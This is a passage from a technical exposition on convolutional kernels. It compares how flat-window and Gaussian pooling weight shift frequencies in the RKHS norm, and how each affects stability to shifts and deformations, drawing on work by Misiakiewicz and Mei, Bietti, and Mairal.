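A window that leaves out a single position behaves quite differently from a global one. For ω = d − 1, the closed form gives κ_0 = d − 1 and κ_j = 1/(d − 1) at every other frequency. On 30 pixels with a window of 29, the invariant functions have weight 29 and all the rest have weight 1/29, which is 841 times smaller. The kernel can again represent every local function, but it heavily penalises those that are not invariant, and the penalty is the same for a slow drift around the circle as for the fastest alternation.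 This is because averaging all but one position amounts to taking the global total and subtracting the response at the missing position. The subtracted response carries all the information about location and weights all frequencies equally.

### Frequencies that the kernel cannot learn

κ_j is zero when the numerator sin(πjω/d) vanishes and the denominator does not. This happens when jω is a multiple of d but j is not. The zeros are the multiples of

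d / gcd(ω, d)

between 0 and d, where gcd is the greatest common divisor, and there are gcd(ω, d) − 1 of them. For d = 30 and ω = 5 the divisor is 5, so the zeros lie at j = 6, 12, 18 and 24. A wave with j = 6 repeats every five positions. A window of five covers exactly one cycle, and the average is zero wherever the window sits.

The appendix to Misiakiewicz and Mei's paper mistakenly gives this condition as multiples of gcd(ω, d). That would put five zeros at 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25, where the weight is actually 0.2, but the paper reports four zeros. The main text states the condition correctly, as d dividing jω.

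If pooling sets a component's eigenvalue to zero, the component lies outside the RKHS and the kernel cannot learn it from any amount of data. For example, suppose the target sums the products x_ix_{i+1} at every fifth position only, i = 5, 10, …, 30. Its coefficients are the sum of their average, which is 1/5 at all 30 positions, and a remainder. The average has shift frequency 0. The remainder repeats every five positions and sums to zero over each cycle, so it consists entirely of the frequencies 6, 12, 18 and 24. The pooled kernel can learn only the average part, which is one fifth of the sum over all positions. The remainder, which it cannot learn, accounts for 80% of the target's variance. The unpooled kernel can learn the whole target.

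Pooling removes four of the thirty frequencies from every shape. If h has no zero coefficients, 13,313 of the 15,361 dimensions remain for patches of ten pixels.

If ω and d have no common divisor greater than 1, no weight is exactly zero, and the pooled kernel can represent the same functions as the unpooled one. But some weights can be so small that in practice they are hardly better than zero. With d = 30 and ω = 7, the weight is 7 at j = 0 and 0.0016 at j = 13, so the regression needs about 4,300 times as much data for the j = 13 component as for the j = 0 component.

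The zeros also make the effect of the window size irregular. On the circle of six pixels with patches of three and h(t) = e^t, the plain and alternating sums of the six neighbouring pairs both had a squared norm of about 25 without pooling. A window of two positions halves the squared norm of the plain sum and removes the alternating sum from the RKHS. With a window of three, the alternating sum is in the RKHS again, with a squared norm of about 74 against 8 for the plain sum, a ratio of ω² = 9. On any circle with an even number of pixels, even windows exclude alternating functions, because an even number of alternating signs cancels exactly, while odd windows keep them.

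### Other filters

The same derivation works for any set of pooling weights τ_s. The entry M_r becomes the sum of τ_sτ_{s+r} over all s, which is the overlap of the filter with a shifted copy of itself, and the frequency weight becomes

κ_j = |τ̂_j|²,

the squared size of the filter's Fourier transform. The square appears because both signals pass through the filter. The weights now sum to d times the sum of the squared τ_s, so the total is d whenever the squares sum to one. The flat window satisfies this with τ_s = 1/√ω at each of its ω positions. Gaussian filters obey the same rule.

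The preference for low frequencies comes from the averaging, not from the rule itself. A filter with weights 1/√2 and −1/√2 takes differences between neighbouring positions and gives κ_j = 2 sin²(πj/d). This is 0 for shift-invariant functions and 2 for alternating ones, so a kernel with this filter would learn the alternating functions most easily and could never learn the invariant ones.

*Approximation and Learning with Deep Convolutional Models* (Bietti, 2021) derives the rule differently. It writes a function as a sum of one patch function per position and examines how these patch functions vary along the circle. The norm divides their Fourier transform over positions by the transform of the filter, and squaring this gives the penalty factor 1/κ_j. Because patches overlap, several choices of patch functions can produce the same total, and the norm uses the choice with the smallest penalty.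 The norm therefore penalises patch functions that do not vary smoothly across positions. The derivation holds for real-valued signals and makes no assumption about the data distribution, since the RKHS norm depends only on the kernel. Under global pooling, all positions share a single patch function g, and the penalty reduces to the squared norm of g.

Some kernels apply the filter to only one of the two signals. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna (2021), in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, take a kernel that compares whole signals and average it over transformed copies of x, leaving y unchanged. They describe the averaging as a smoothing operator that attenuates the less invariant components. For shifts on a circle, the factor at frequency j is τ̂_j instead of its square.

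This matters because τ̂_j can be negative. Symmetric, non-negative weights do not rule this out without a further condition, although their lemma states that they do. For example, equal weights of ⅓ on the shifts by −1, 0 and 1 give an alternating function the factor (−1 + 1 − 1)/3 = −⅓. If the original kernel has a positive eigenvalue for that function, the averaged one has a negative eigenvalue and is no longer a valid kernel. Filtering both signals avoids the problem because the factor is then squared and cannot be negative.

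### Data that are not uniform

The pooled kernel H_ω also has a one-sided form. Collecting the terms with the same distance between patches gives

H_ω(x, y) = Σ_r M_r H(t_r·x, y),

where r runs over the shifts in both directions. Pooling over a flat window is therefore the same as comparing y with shifted copies of x, using triangular weights.

This form shows that the factor κ_j in Proposition 2 requires only that a shifted signal be as likely as the original, although the explicit formula r(S)ξ_{q,ℓ}/d requires uniform data. A kernel's eigenfunctions are those of the operator that maps f to the average of K(x, y)f(y) over random y. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna note that for their averaged kernels, this operator is the original one followed by smoothing. The same holds for H_ω, and smoothing multiplies any function of shift frequency j by κ_j. If a shifted signal is as likely as the original,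 the unpooled kernel's operator commutes with shifts, so we can choose its eigenfunctions to have definite shift frequencies. Pooling then multiplies the eigenvalue of each one by κ_j. Photographs do not quite satisfy this condition, since they have edges and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle.

Pooling can change the total of the eigenvalues when the data are correlated. In the earlier example of four correlated pixels, the eigenvalues are ½ for the plain sum, ¼ for each of the two intermediate waves and 0 for the alternating sum. Pooling over two positions multiplies them by 2, 1, 1 and 0, giving 1, ¼, ¼ and 0, so the total rises from 1 to 1.5. The multipliers still sum to 4, but the largest one applies to the plain sum, which already had the largest eigenvalue. Pooling therefore raises the plain sum's eigenvalue from twice that of each intermediate wave to four times.

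## How do average pooling and a Gaussian filter differ in what they penalise?

Average pooling weights every position inside its window equally and ignores everything outside. Misiakiewicz and Mei note that convolutional kernels often use a weighted average instead, and that Gaussian weights are a popular choice. The choice of filter affects only the frequency weights κ_j, so comparing the two filters means comparing two lists of d numbers.

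### The Gaussian-weighted kernel

Misiakiewicz and Mei define the kernel as

H_τ(x, y) = (1/d) Σ_k Σ_{s,s′} τ(s) τ(s′) h(⟨x_(k+s), y_(k+s′)⟩/q),

where k, s and s′ all run over the d positions on the circle and

τ(s) = e^(−|s|²/(2σ²)) / (√(2π)·σ).

Here |s| is the distance from position 0 to position s, going the shorter way round, and the bandwidth σ sets the width of the Gaussian.

With a Gaussian filter, the kernel compares every patch of x with every patch of y, but distant pairs count for very little. Summing the products τ(s)τ(s + r) over s gives the weight M_r of two patches at distance r. This weight is proportional to e^(−r²/(4σ²)), a bell curve √2 times as wide as the filter. For σ² = 2, the weights at distances 0 to 5, relative to the weight at distance 0, are 1, 0.88, 0.61, 0.32, 0.14 and 0.04. Average pooling over a window of five gives 1, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which differ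 from the Gaussian weights by less than 0.09 at every distance.

The Fourier transform of a bell curve is again a bell curve, which gives the frequency weights a simple form. Relative to the weight at j = 0, they are

κ_j/κ_0 ≈ e^(−(2πσj/d)²)

for j up to d/2, and κ_{d−j} = κ_j. The formula is approximate because the positions are whole numbers. For σ of about one pixel or more it is very accurate except near the top of the range. At j = d/2, the waves running clockwise and anticlockwise are the same list of numbers, so both contribute equally. This doubles the transform and makes the weight four times what the formula gives.

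In their appendix, Misiakiewicz and Mei plot κ_j on a circle of 101 positions for several window lengths ω and several values of σ². They note that a faster decay means a heavier penalty on high frequencies. Comparing the two plots needs some care because they scale the two kernels differently. In H_ω, κ_0 equals ω. In H_τ, the filter weights add up to about 1 as long as σ is at least half a pixel, so κ_0 is about 1 whatever the width. Because of these different constants, widening a flat window seems to strengthen the low frequencies, while widening a Gaussian seems only to weaken the others.

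Choosing 101 also keeps the flat window's weights from being exactly zero, because 101 is prime and the window is shorter than the circle. With ω = 5, for example, the weight at j = 20 is 0.0006, compared with 5 at j = 0.

### Two filters of equal width

Dividing each weight by κ_0 puts both filters on one scale, and the remaining choice is which σ to compare with which ω. The behaviour at low frequencies settles it. Suppose a filter is symmetric and its weights add up to 1. Its transform at frequency j is the weighted average of cos(2πjs/d) over the offsets s. For a slow wave, the cosine is close to 1 − (2πjs/d)²/2, so the average is close to 1 − (2πj/d)²·v/2, where v is the variance of the filter (the weighted average of s²). Squaring gives

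κ_j/κ_0 ≈ 1 − (2πj/d)²·v.

Two filters with the same variance therefore treat slow waves alike, whatever their shapes. A flat window of ω positions has variance (ω² − 1)/12, which is 2 for ω = 5, and the matching Gaussian has σ² = 2. On a circle of 30 positions, the formulas give these relative weights:

| Shift frequency j | Flat window, ω = 5 | Gaussian, σ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
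| 2 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.042 |
| 7 | 0.022 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.061 | 0.0008 |
| 12 | 0 | 0.000003 |
| 15 | 0.04 | 0.00000001 |

These values are calculated, not measured. Up to j = 3 the columns differ by less than a tenth. The flat window penalises more heavily from j = 4 to j = 6, and the Gaussian does from j = 7 onwards, except at j = 12, where the flat window's weight is exactly zero. The flat window's weights rise again after each zero, while the Gaussian's keep falling throughout the range.

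Scaling the Gaussian so that its frequency weights add up to d, like those of the flat window, gives it κ_0 = 5.01. The flat window has κ_0 = 5, so the two kernels favour shift-invariant functions almost equally. But the flat window gives 7.6% of its total weight to the 15 highest frequencies, from 8 to 22, while the Gaussian gives them only 0.16%.

According to the shrinkage formula, learning an alternating function takes 25 times as much data as learning its shift-invariant counterpart with the flat window, and about 93 million times as much with the Gaussian. If 1,000 examples were enough to recover half of the invariant function, the Gaussian kernel would need about 93 billion to recover half of the alternating one. That is more than 80 times the number of different 30-pixel signals.

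Average pooling penalises more than the Gaussian at frequencies where the flat window's response is zero. For example, if the target sums the products x_ix_{i+1} at every fifth position, the flat window's kernel can learn only 20% of its variance. With the Gaussian, frequencies 6 and 24, which hold another 40% of the variance, can still be learned, but need about 24 times as much data as frequency 0. Frequencies 12 and 18 would need about 300,000 times as much as frequency 0.

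A tiny weight is much better than a zero weight in one special case, when the labels contain no noise, λ is zero and there are more examples than independent functions in the RKHS. The regression then fits every function in the RKHS exactly, including those with very small eigenvalues. In principle, the Gaussian kernel can therefore learn any local function, while the kernel with the flat window still cannot learn four of the thirty frequencies. Even slight label noise removes this advantage, because the fit amplifies noise most along the components with the smallest eigenvalues.

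### Sharp edges leave high frequencies

The flat window's weights come back after each zero because the window starts and stops abruptly. To see this, move along the filter and record the change from each weight to the next. For a flat window of height 1 the list of changes is zero everywhere except for a +1 where the window begins and a −1 just after it ends. The Fourier transform of two such spikes, ω positions apart, has size 2|sin(πjω/d)|. It vanishes when a whole number of cycles fits between the edges and is largest when half a cycle is left over. Replacing a list by its changes multiplies the size of its transform by 2 sin(πj/d), so dividing by this factor recovers the transform of the window itself:

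|sin(πjω/d)| / sin(πj/d).

Squaring it and dividing by ω gives the closed form for κ_j. The numerator comes entirely from the window's two edges and oscillates between 0 and 1 at all frequencies. Only the denominator steadily reduces the weight as the frequency rises, and it never exceeds 1. So wherever the numerator reaches 1, the relative weight is at least 1/ω², or 0.04 for a window of five.

The bumps between the zeros, called side lobes, get narrower as the window widens. The distant ones also get lower, but on a large circle the first still peaks at about 4.7% of κ_0 for any wide window. A function in that frequency band needs only about 21 times as much data as an invariant one, while functions at slightly lower frequencies may be impossible to learn.

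The Gaussian has no edges, and the difference between neighbouring weights changes gradually, so the filter passes little at high frequencies. It also lacks the odd–even effect of flat windows, since increasing σ smoothly lowers the weight of alternating functions.

The gap between the filters is smaller when both are narrow. A pooling window of three positions has variance 2/3, and its relative weight at the highest frequency is 1/9, or 0.11. A Gaussian with the same variance has a weight of 0.006 there, which is 20 times smaller but not negligible.

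The Gaussian is also safer for kernels that filter only one of the two signals. A flat window can make such a kernel invalid because the window's transform takes negative values. In the example above, a Gaussian that extends over the whole circle has a positive transform at every frequency, so the kernel stays valid.

In images, a square average-pooling window penalises waves in some directions much more than others, whereas a Gaussian's weight depends almost entirely on wavelength. The square window averages over rows and columns separately, so its weight for a wave with j_1 cycles across and j_2 cycles down is the product of the two one-dimensional weights. On a 30 × 30 image whose edges wrap round, a horizontal wave with frequencies (7, 0) has almost the same wavelength as a diagonal wave with frequencies (5, 5). The 5 × 5 flat window gives the horizontal wave a relative weight of 0.022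 and the diagonal wave 0.0016, a ratio of 14. The matching Gaussian gives them 0.014 and 0.012.

### Averaging more than once

Averaging twice with a flat window is the same as averaging once with a triangular one. For ω = 5, the triangular window's weights are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, divided by 25. Applying filters in sequence multiplies their transforms, so the second pass squares the relative frequency weights and leaves the zeros at the same frequencies. The relative weight drops from 0.061 to 0.0037 at j = 9, and from 0.04 to 0.0016 at j = 15.

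Part of this reduction is due to greater width, because the variance has doubled from 2 to 4. A fairer test keeps the variance at 2 and splits it into several passes. Three passes with a window of three have a total variance of 3 × 2/3 = 2 and form the filter (1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1)/27. Its relative weights are 0.44 at j = 3, 0.025 at j = 6, 0.000004 at j = 9 and 0.0014 at j = 15. The flat window's large side lobe at j = 9 has nearly vanished, but the alternating component at j = 15 still has far more weight than under the ideal Gaussian. Eight passes with a window of two also have a variance of 2. They form a filter with weights from Pascal's triangle, whose frequency weights fall steadily from 1 to exactly 0 at j = 15, with no side lobes.

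Repeated averaging approaches a Gaussian filter, by the central limit theorem. The Myrtle kernels are a family of deep convolutional kernels that use small flat windows. Bietti notes that some of them apply several flat averages in a row, which is equivalent to applying a single larger and smoother filter. The flat window in one layer may therefore be a poor guide to the penalty on shift frequencies if the next layer averages again. The equivalence holds only if nothing nonlinear comes between the averages. If a patch kernel separates them, the second average acts on different functions and the weights do not simply multiply.

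### Gaussian filters in practice stop short

Gaussian pooling was first used in this literature to compute a kernel. *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Mairal, Koniusz and colleagues, 2014) defines a kernel that compares every location z in one image with every location z′ in the other and multiplies each comparison by e^(−|z−z′|²/(2β²)). This factor plays the role of M_r. The kernel hardly depends on position when β is large, but compares only matching locations when β is small. To make the kernel computable, the paper writes the factor as an integral of products of two narrower Gaussians. Each narrower Gaussian involves only one of the images, so it can serve as a pooling filter. Its weights are proportional to e^(−|u−z|²/β²), so its standard deviation is σ = β/√2.

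They set β to the downsampling factor Δ times the distance between neighbouring pixels, so σ = Δ/√2 pixels. For Δ = 2 this gives σ² = 2, the same Gaussian as in the table. They chose this width to reduce aliasing, a signal-processing error in which keeping only one of every Δ positions makes fast waves indistinguishable from slower ones. The filter weakens the fast waves before downsampling. With Δ = 2 on a circle of 30, 15 positions remain, and these can represent waves of up to seven cycles. The filter therefore needs to suppress frequencies 8 to 22, which hold 7.6% of the flat window's weight and 0.16% of the Gaussian's.

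Mairal (2016), in *End-to-End Kernel Learning with Supervised Convolutional Kernel Networks*, kept the Gaussian weights and set their width in the same way. He noted that the factor Δ need not be a whole number, and several layers of his image classifier used Δ = √2, which gives σ = 1. A flat window with the same variance would need 3.6 positions, so flat windows can't follow this rule exactly.

A bell curve never reaches zero, but a program has to stop somewhere. Bietti describes his filters as having size 2Δ + 1 and bandwidth √2·Δ, "following" Mairal, and gives no formula for the bandwidth. The size means that the filter stops Δ positions from its centre. The bandwidth could mean three different things:

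- If it is the standard deviation, then σ = √2·Δ.
- If it is the number b in e^(−u²/b²), the form that Mairal and colleagues used in 2014, then σ = Δ.
- If Bietti used the same filter as Mairal, then σ = Δ/√2, and the √2 is on the wrong side of the fraction.

The README for Bietti's *ckn_kernel* package on GitHub (under abietti) does not settle the question, because it lists "gaussian", "average" and "strided" as pooling options without giving a width for any of them. The last interpretation seems the most likely, since Bietti says he follows Mairal and the two earlier papers lead to σ = Δ/√2. But his sentence, read plainly, supports the first interpretation, and the difference between the two is large.

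For Δ = 2 the filter covers five positions, the same as the flat window. The weights for the different values of σ, again calculated for d = 30, are:

| Filter | Outermost weight ÷ central weight | κ_6/κ_0 | κ_9/κ_0 | κ_15/κ_0 | Share of total weight at j = 8 to 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, five positions | 1 | 0 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 7.6% |
| σ = 2√2, five positions | 0.78 | 0.005 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 4.4% |
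| σ = 2, five positions | 0.61 | 0.020 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 2.1% |
| σ = √2, five positions | 0.37 | 0.072 | 0.0005 | 0.003 | 0.27% |
| σ = √2, whole circle | about 0 | 0.042 | 0.0008 | 0.00000001 | 0.16% |

With σ = 2√2, the filter is much closer to a flat window than to a bell curve. Its outermost weights are still 78% of the central one, and they drop to zero at the next position. An uncut Gaussian of that width would have a relative weight below 10^(−12) at the highest frequency, so nearly all of the 0.023 comes from cutting the filter off at five positions. Increasing σ without adding positions does not help, because it only makes the weights more equal.

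Truncating the Gaussian does less damage at σ = √2. The fast frequencies hold 0.27% of the weight, close to the full Gaussian's 0.16%, which is probably good enough for anti-aliasing. But the weight at the top frequency is about 270,000 times the ideal value, and the weights no longer fall steadily, rising from 0.0001 at j = 12 to 0.003 at j = 15. The transform is also no longer guaranteed to be positive. At j = 9, for example, it is slightly negative.

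Larger pooling factors have the same problem, because the outermost weight relative to the centre depends only on the ratio of σ to Δ. Bietti also pools with Δ = 5, where the filter has 11 positions. The relative weight at the highest frequency is then 0.008 for a flat window, 0.005 for σ = √2·Δ and 0.001 for σ = Δ/√2.

A longer filter would remove most of the difference. Mairal and colleagues suggested ignoring the Gaussian terms only at distances of 2β or more. With their choice of β, that distance is 2Δ positions, twice as far as a filter of size 2Δ + 1 extends. For Δ = 2 and σ = √2, using nine positions instead of five lowers the relative weight at the highest frequency from 0.003 to about 0.000001.

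Bietti's filters, which outperformed flat averages on images, were truncated Gaussians, so their accuracy is evidence about truncated filters rather than ideal ones. With Δ = 2, the flat window penalises an alternating function 25 times as much as an invariant one. The ratio is 43 for a truncated Gaussian with σ = 2√2 and about 340 for one with σ = √2. If the Gaussian with σ = √2 extends around the whole circle, the ratio rises to 93 million.

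## Does pooling make the learned function smoother?

Pooling makes a function's output change less when the input shifts by a few pixels. It does not blur the input or directly make the output less sensitive to changes in pixel values. People call all three effects "smoothing", but the RKHS norm penalises variation with position separately from variation with patch content.

### Position and content

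In his Proposition 1, as mentioned earlier, Bietti writes a learned function as a sum of one patch function per position:

f(x) = Σ_u G_u(x_(u)).

At a fixed position u, G_u is an ordinary function of q pixels, which may be gentle or abrupt. For a fixed patch content z, the values G_1(z), …, G_d(z) form a list of numbers around the circle, which may vary slowly or quickly. In the notation used so far, the norm is

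‖f‖² = min d · Σ_j ‖Ĝ_j‖²_h / κ_j.

Here Ĝ_j is the j-th Fourier component of the functions G_u along the circle, ‖·‖_h is the norm of the patch kernel h, and the minimum is over all choices of G_u that add up to f. The filter enters only through κ_j, and the patch kernel only through ‖·‖_h. A stronger filter therefore increases the penalty on patch functions that change quickly from one position to the next, but it does not change the penalty on an abrupt patch function relative to a smooth one.

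The factor r(S) in the eigenvalues also comes from the minimum. A product of pixels that fits inside each of r patches can be split into r equal parts, one for each patch. Each part has 1/r² of the whole product's penalty, so the total penalty is 1/r as large.

The measure of abruptness depends on h. For ±1 pixels, it is the degree. For real-valued patches and the kernel of a wide layer of ReLU units, Bietti notes that the norm behaves like a measure of derivatives, whose order must exceed (q − 1)/2 for a patch of q numbers, or 4.5 for a patch of ten pixels and 14.5 for a patch that covers all 30 pixels of a signal. How smooth the function must be in the pixel values therefore depends strongly on patch size and not at all on pooling.

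The squared norms of four functions show the two penalties side by side. The signal has 30 pixels, the patches have ten, h(t) = e^t, and each sum has been divided by √30:

| Function | No pooling | Flat window, ω = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the pixels | 29 | 5.7 |
| Sum of the pixels with alternating signs | 29 | 143 |
| Sum of the triples x_ix_{i+1}x_{i+2} | 3,600 | 720 |
| Sum of the triples with alternating signs | 3,600 | 18,000 |

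Pooling raises the ratio between plain and alternating sums from 1 to 25, but the ratio between triples and single pixels is about 126 in both columns.

Flipping one pixel directly tests how sensitive a function is to pixel values. In a wave ψ_{j,S} built from products of ℓ pixels, each pixel appears in ℓ of the d products. Flipping it reverses the sign of those products, so the squared change in the output is 4ℓ/d on average, regardless of the shift frequency j. On 30 pixels, this average is 0.13 for a sum of single pixels and 0.4 for a sum of products of three pixels, whether or not the signs in the sum alternate.

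Pooling can even make the fitted function rougher in this sense. In the earlier example, it moved the plain sum of triples ahead of the alternating sum of pairs. If the target contains both and the dataset is large enough to learn only one, the pooled kernel recovers the sum of triples, which has the higher degree. Pooling also does not suppress every function that responds to fine detail in the picture. Some of these functions, such as the count of sign changes, have shift frequency 0.

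### A shift of one pixel

Misiakiewicz and Mei describe low-frequency functions as stable under small shifts. Their frequency weights also determine how stable, and the figures below come from calculation, not measurement. Shifting the input by one pixel moves every product in ψ_{j,S} along by one place, so

ψ_{j,S}(t_1·x) = e^(−2πi·j/d) · ψ_{j,S}(x).

The difference between the two outputs is therefore the original wave times e^(−2πi·j/d) − 1, a number whose squared size is 4 sin²(πj/d). This is 0 for an invariant function and 4 for an alternating one. The norm limits how large each wave can be, since a wave with unpooled eigenvalue λ_S has a mean square of at most ‖f‖² · κ_jλ_S. Multiplying the two factors gives

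average of |f(t_1·x) − f(x)|² ≤ ‖f‖² · λ_max · max_j [4 sin²(πj/d) · κ_j],

where λ_max is the largest unpooled eigenvalue. The same bound holds for each individual signal if h(1) replaces λ_max. That version needs no assumption about the data, because a shift only moves the list of patch features around the circle.

The filter affects only the last factor. To compare filters, set κ_0 = 1. Without pooling, the factor is 4 on a circle with an even number of pixels. For a flat window, the sine in the denominator of κ_j cancels and leaves

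4 sin²(πjω/d)/ω²,

which is never more than 4/ω², or 0.16 for ω = 5. The number has a simple explanation. Moving a window of five by one place drops one position and adds another, each with weight 1/5, so the average can change by at most 2/5, and 0.4² is 0.16.

For the Gaussian, with t = 2πj/d, the factor is at most t²e^(−σ²t²), because 4 sin²(t/2) is at most t². This upper bound is largest at t = 1/σ, where it equals 1/(eσ²), or about 0.37/σ². A Gaussian with σ² = 2 has the same variance as a flat window of five. Its bound is 0.18, and its exact maximum on 30 positions is 0.17. For wide windows of matched variance, the Gaussian's bound is about 10% higher than the flat window's.

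Although the flat window gives fast waves so much more weight, they change the output no more than slow ones do with each shift, because the window still makes them small enough. For example, suppose two waves each use a squared-norm budget of 1, in units where the unpooled eigenvalue is 1. Under the flat window, the wave at j = 3 has size 0.65 and changes by 0.62 of its size with each shift, while the alternating wave at j = 15 has size 0.2 and changes by twice its size. Both outputs change by 0.4.

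The guarantee is informative only for short shifts. A shift of s pixels is s one-pixel shifts, so with a flat window the output changes by at most 2s/ω. Two outputs on this scale cannot differ by more than 2, so the bound gives no information once s reaches ω. The Gaussian's bound grows by 0.61/σ per pixel and stops being informative at about 3.3σ, which is 4.7 pixels for σ² = 2.

### Changes that reverse direction

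A one-pixel difference is a coarse measure of smoothness. It cannot distinguish an output that drifts steadily as the input moves from one that jumps up and down. The second difference,

f(t_2·x) − 2f(t_1·x) + f(x),

is zero for a steady drift and large for a zigzag. Taking differences again multiplies each wave by the same number as before, so each order adds another factor of 4 sin²(πj/d) to the bound. For a flat window the limit on second differences is 16/ω². For a Gaussian it is 4/(e²σ⁴), about 0.54/σ⁴. These are the limits for the two matched filters, again with κ_0 = 1 and again calculated:

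| Order of difference | No pooling | Flat window, ω = 5 | Gaussian, σ² = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Second | 16 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
| Third | 64 | 2.56 | 0.17 |

The flat window divides the unpooled limit by 25 at every order. The Gaussian divides it by 22 at first order, about 120 at second and about 380 at third. The two windows have similar effects at first order, but only the Gaussian also suppresses fast reversals. A function with a small norm can still contain a zigzag of size 0.2 that reverses at every shift under the flat window, while the same norm allows a zigzag of only 0.0001 under the Gaussian.

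Cutting the Gaussian off after five positions does little harm by this measure. With σ = √2 on 30 positions, the limit on second differences is 0.11 for the full Gaussian, 0.18 for the truncated one and 0.64 for the flat window. So the choice between a flat window and a Gaussian matters if the output has to vary gradually over several shifts, but hardly matters if the output only has to stay nearly the same under a one-pixel shift.

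### Stretching and warping

Objects in photographs tilt, stretch and bend as well as shift, and handwritten 5s are slightly warped versions of one another. *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (Bietti and Mairal, 2017) proves a bound on how much such deformations change the representation given by a convolutional kernel with any number of layers.

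A deformation moves the image content at each point by some displacement, which may differ from point to point. Let M be the largest displacement and D the largest rate at which the displacement changes from place to place. A pure shift by two pixels has M = 2 and D = 0. Stretching a 100-pixel image by 2% from one edge has M = 2 and D = 0.02. If x′ is the deformed version of x, and φ(x) is the vector that an L-layer kernel assigns to x, the bound is

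‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖ ≤ [C_1(1 + L)·D + C_2·M/σ_L] · ‖x‖,

where σ_L is the width of the last pooling filter and C_1 and C_2 are constants. Since the output of f changes by at most ‖f‖ times this distance, any function with a small norm inherits the stability.

The proof compares deforming the image before a layer with deforming the output after it. For a pure shift the order makes no difference, so the layers add no error and only the second term remains, which measures how far the final pooled output moves. For other deformations the order matters slightly, so each layer adds an error proportional to D, and these errors accumulate with depth.

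On a one-dimensional signal, C_2 is about 1.6 for a Gaussian filter. The theorem's bound for a shift is therefore 1.6/σ per pixel, compared with 0.61/σ from the frequency weights. The theorem's bound is looser, but it also holds when each point moves by a different amount.

The theorem requires D to be at most ½, which guarantees that the deformation is reversible. It also assumes that signals are defined on a continuous, unbounded line or plane, so there are no borders. Every layer must pool with a Gaussian filter, and a slight blur must come before the first layer. The radius of each patch must be at most a fixed multiple of the pooling width in the layer below. The patch kernels must not increase distances between patches. A steeper patch kernel weakens the bound by a constant factor per layer, about 1.5 for the kernel in Bietti and Mairal's experiments.

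The conditions on blur and patch size both concern fine detail in the image. If a patch 100 pixels wide responds to a wave that repeats every four pixels, a 2% stretch shifts the image at one end of the patch by two pixels relative to the other. That is half a cycle, so the wave no longer matches the pattern the patch function responds to. Over a three-pixel patch, the same stretch causes a shift of only 0.06 pixels. This is why C_1 grows with patch size, for images roughly as the cube of the ratio of patch radius to pooling width. The blur removes waves too fine for the first layer to handle.

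Mairal, in *A Kernel Point of View on Convolutional Neural Networks, part II*, concludes from the bound that small patches give more stable representations and that downsampling between layers must be mild to keep all the information in the signal. A network can still become highly shift invariant because the pooling width grows exponentially with the number of layers.

Bietti and Mairal show that the original signal can be recovered from φ(x), so the representation shrinks the differences between an image and its warped copy without discarding them. A function with a large norm can magnify these differences again, and a task that gives different labels to an image and a slightly warped copy requires such a function. For ordinary ReLU networks, which lie outside the RKHS, Bietti and Mairal prove a similar bound in which the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer's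 weights can stretch a vector) replaces ‖f‖.

They also measured stability on images of handwritten digits with a two-layer kernel. The distance between φ(x) and φ(x′) grew almost linearly with the size of the deformation, consistent with the bound. Adding shifts increased the distance, but less when the last layer pooled more widely. Larger patches tended to make the representation less stable. The experiment covers only one reference digit and a few architectures, so it illustrates the theorem but does not test how tight the constants are.

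For a downsampling factor Δ, they used a Gaussian with σ = Δ/√2 and ran the experiment with the *ckn_kernel* package, which Bietti used in his later work on image classification. This makes it more likely that his ambiguous "bandwidth" of √2·Δ also means σ = Δ/√2.

### Is stability a strong assumption?

Four years after the stability theorem, Bietti himself argued that stability explains less than it seems to. The argument starts from a result by Wiatowski and Bölcskei (2015), in *A Mathematical Theory of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Feature Extraction*. If a signal contains no frequencies above R, a deformation changes the signal itself by a limited amount,

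‖x′ − x‖ ≤ C·R·M·‖x‖.

A Lipschitz function is one whose output changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. On signals with a highest frequency, such as digital images, any such function is stable to deformations, even without convolution or pooling. Bietti concludes that deformation stability is not much stronger than Lipschitz continuity, which is known to be a weak assumption in high dimensions.

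The constants matter here, as Bietti acknowledges. If all of a signal's waves are at least 20 pixels long, a shift of one pixel changes the signal by at most 31% of its size. Pooling over five positions limits the change in the features to 40%, so the general argument from Lipschitz continuity does just as well for such a signal. It does worse for rougher signals. In the uniform ±1 signals of Misiakiewicz and Mei, a shift of one pixel changes half the pixels on average, so the shifted signal is as far from the original as an unrelated one. Lipschitz continuity then gives no useful information about shifts, while pooling still limits the change in the features to 40%.

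Photographs lie in between. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, but Wiatowski and Bölcskei concede that sharp edges contain frequencies high enough to make their bound effectively useless for many natural images. Bietti and Mairal make the same comparison in favour of their own theorem, because its shift term does not depend on the signal's highest frequency. The rest of their bound depends on that frequency only logarithmically, through the number of layers.

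Whether stability adds much to Lipschitz continuity is debatable and depends on the signals, but there is firmer support for the claim that stability cannot overcome the curse of dimensionality. In *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability*, Bietti, Venturi and Bruna study d-dimensional signals spread evenly over a sphere and kernels that compare whole signals. If the target is only Lipschitz, the squared error falls with the number of examples n as n^(−2/(d+1)). With d = 30, halving the error takes about 46,000 times as much data.

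Knowing that the target is invariant to shifts reduces the data needed by at most a factor of d, here 30. Stability to local rearrangements of the pixels can reduce it far more. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna model small deformations as permutations that roughly preserve the distances between pixels, and count at least 1.714^d of them, or about 10 million for d = 30. They prove that the saving in data can grow exponentially with d, though it is smaller for kernels whose eigenvalues fall quickly. They note that these permutations resemble shuffling nearby pixels more than bending an image.

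But this kind of saving only reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor. The exponent stays at 2/(d+1), so halving the error again still takes 46,000 times as many examples. Bietti, Venturi and Bruna describe invariance and stability as Lipschitz assumptions under a weaker measure of distance that treats an image and its shifted or warped copies as close together. Changing the exponent requires a different kind of assumption, such as a target that depends only on small patches.

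## How much data does pooling save, and when does it cost data?

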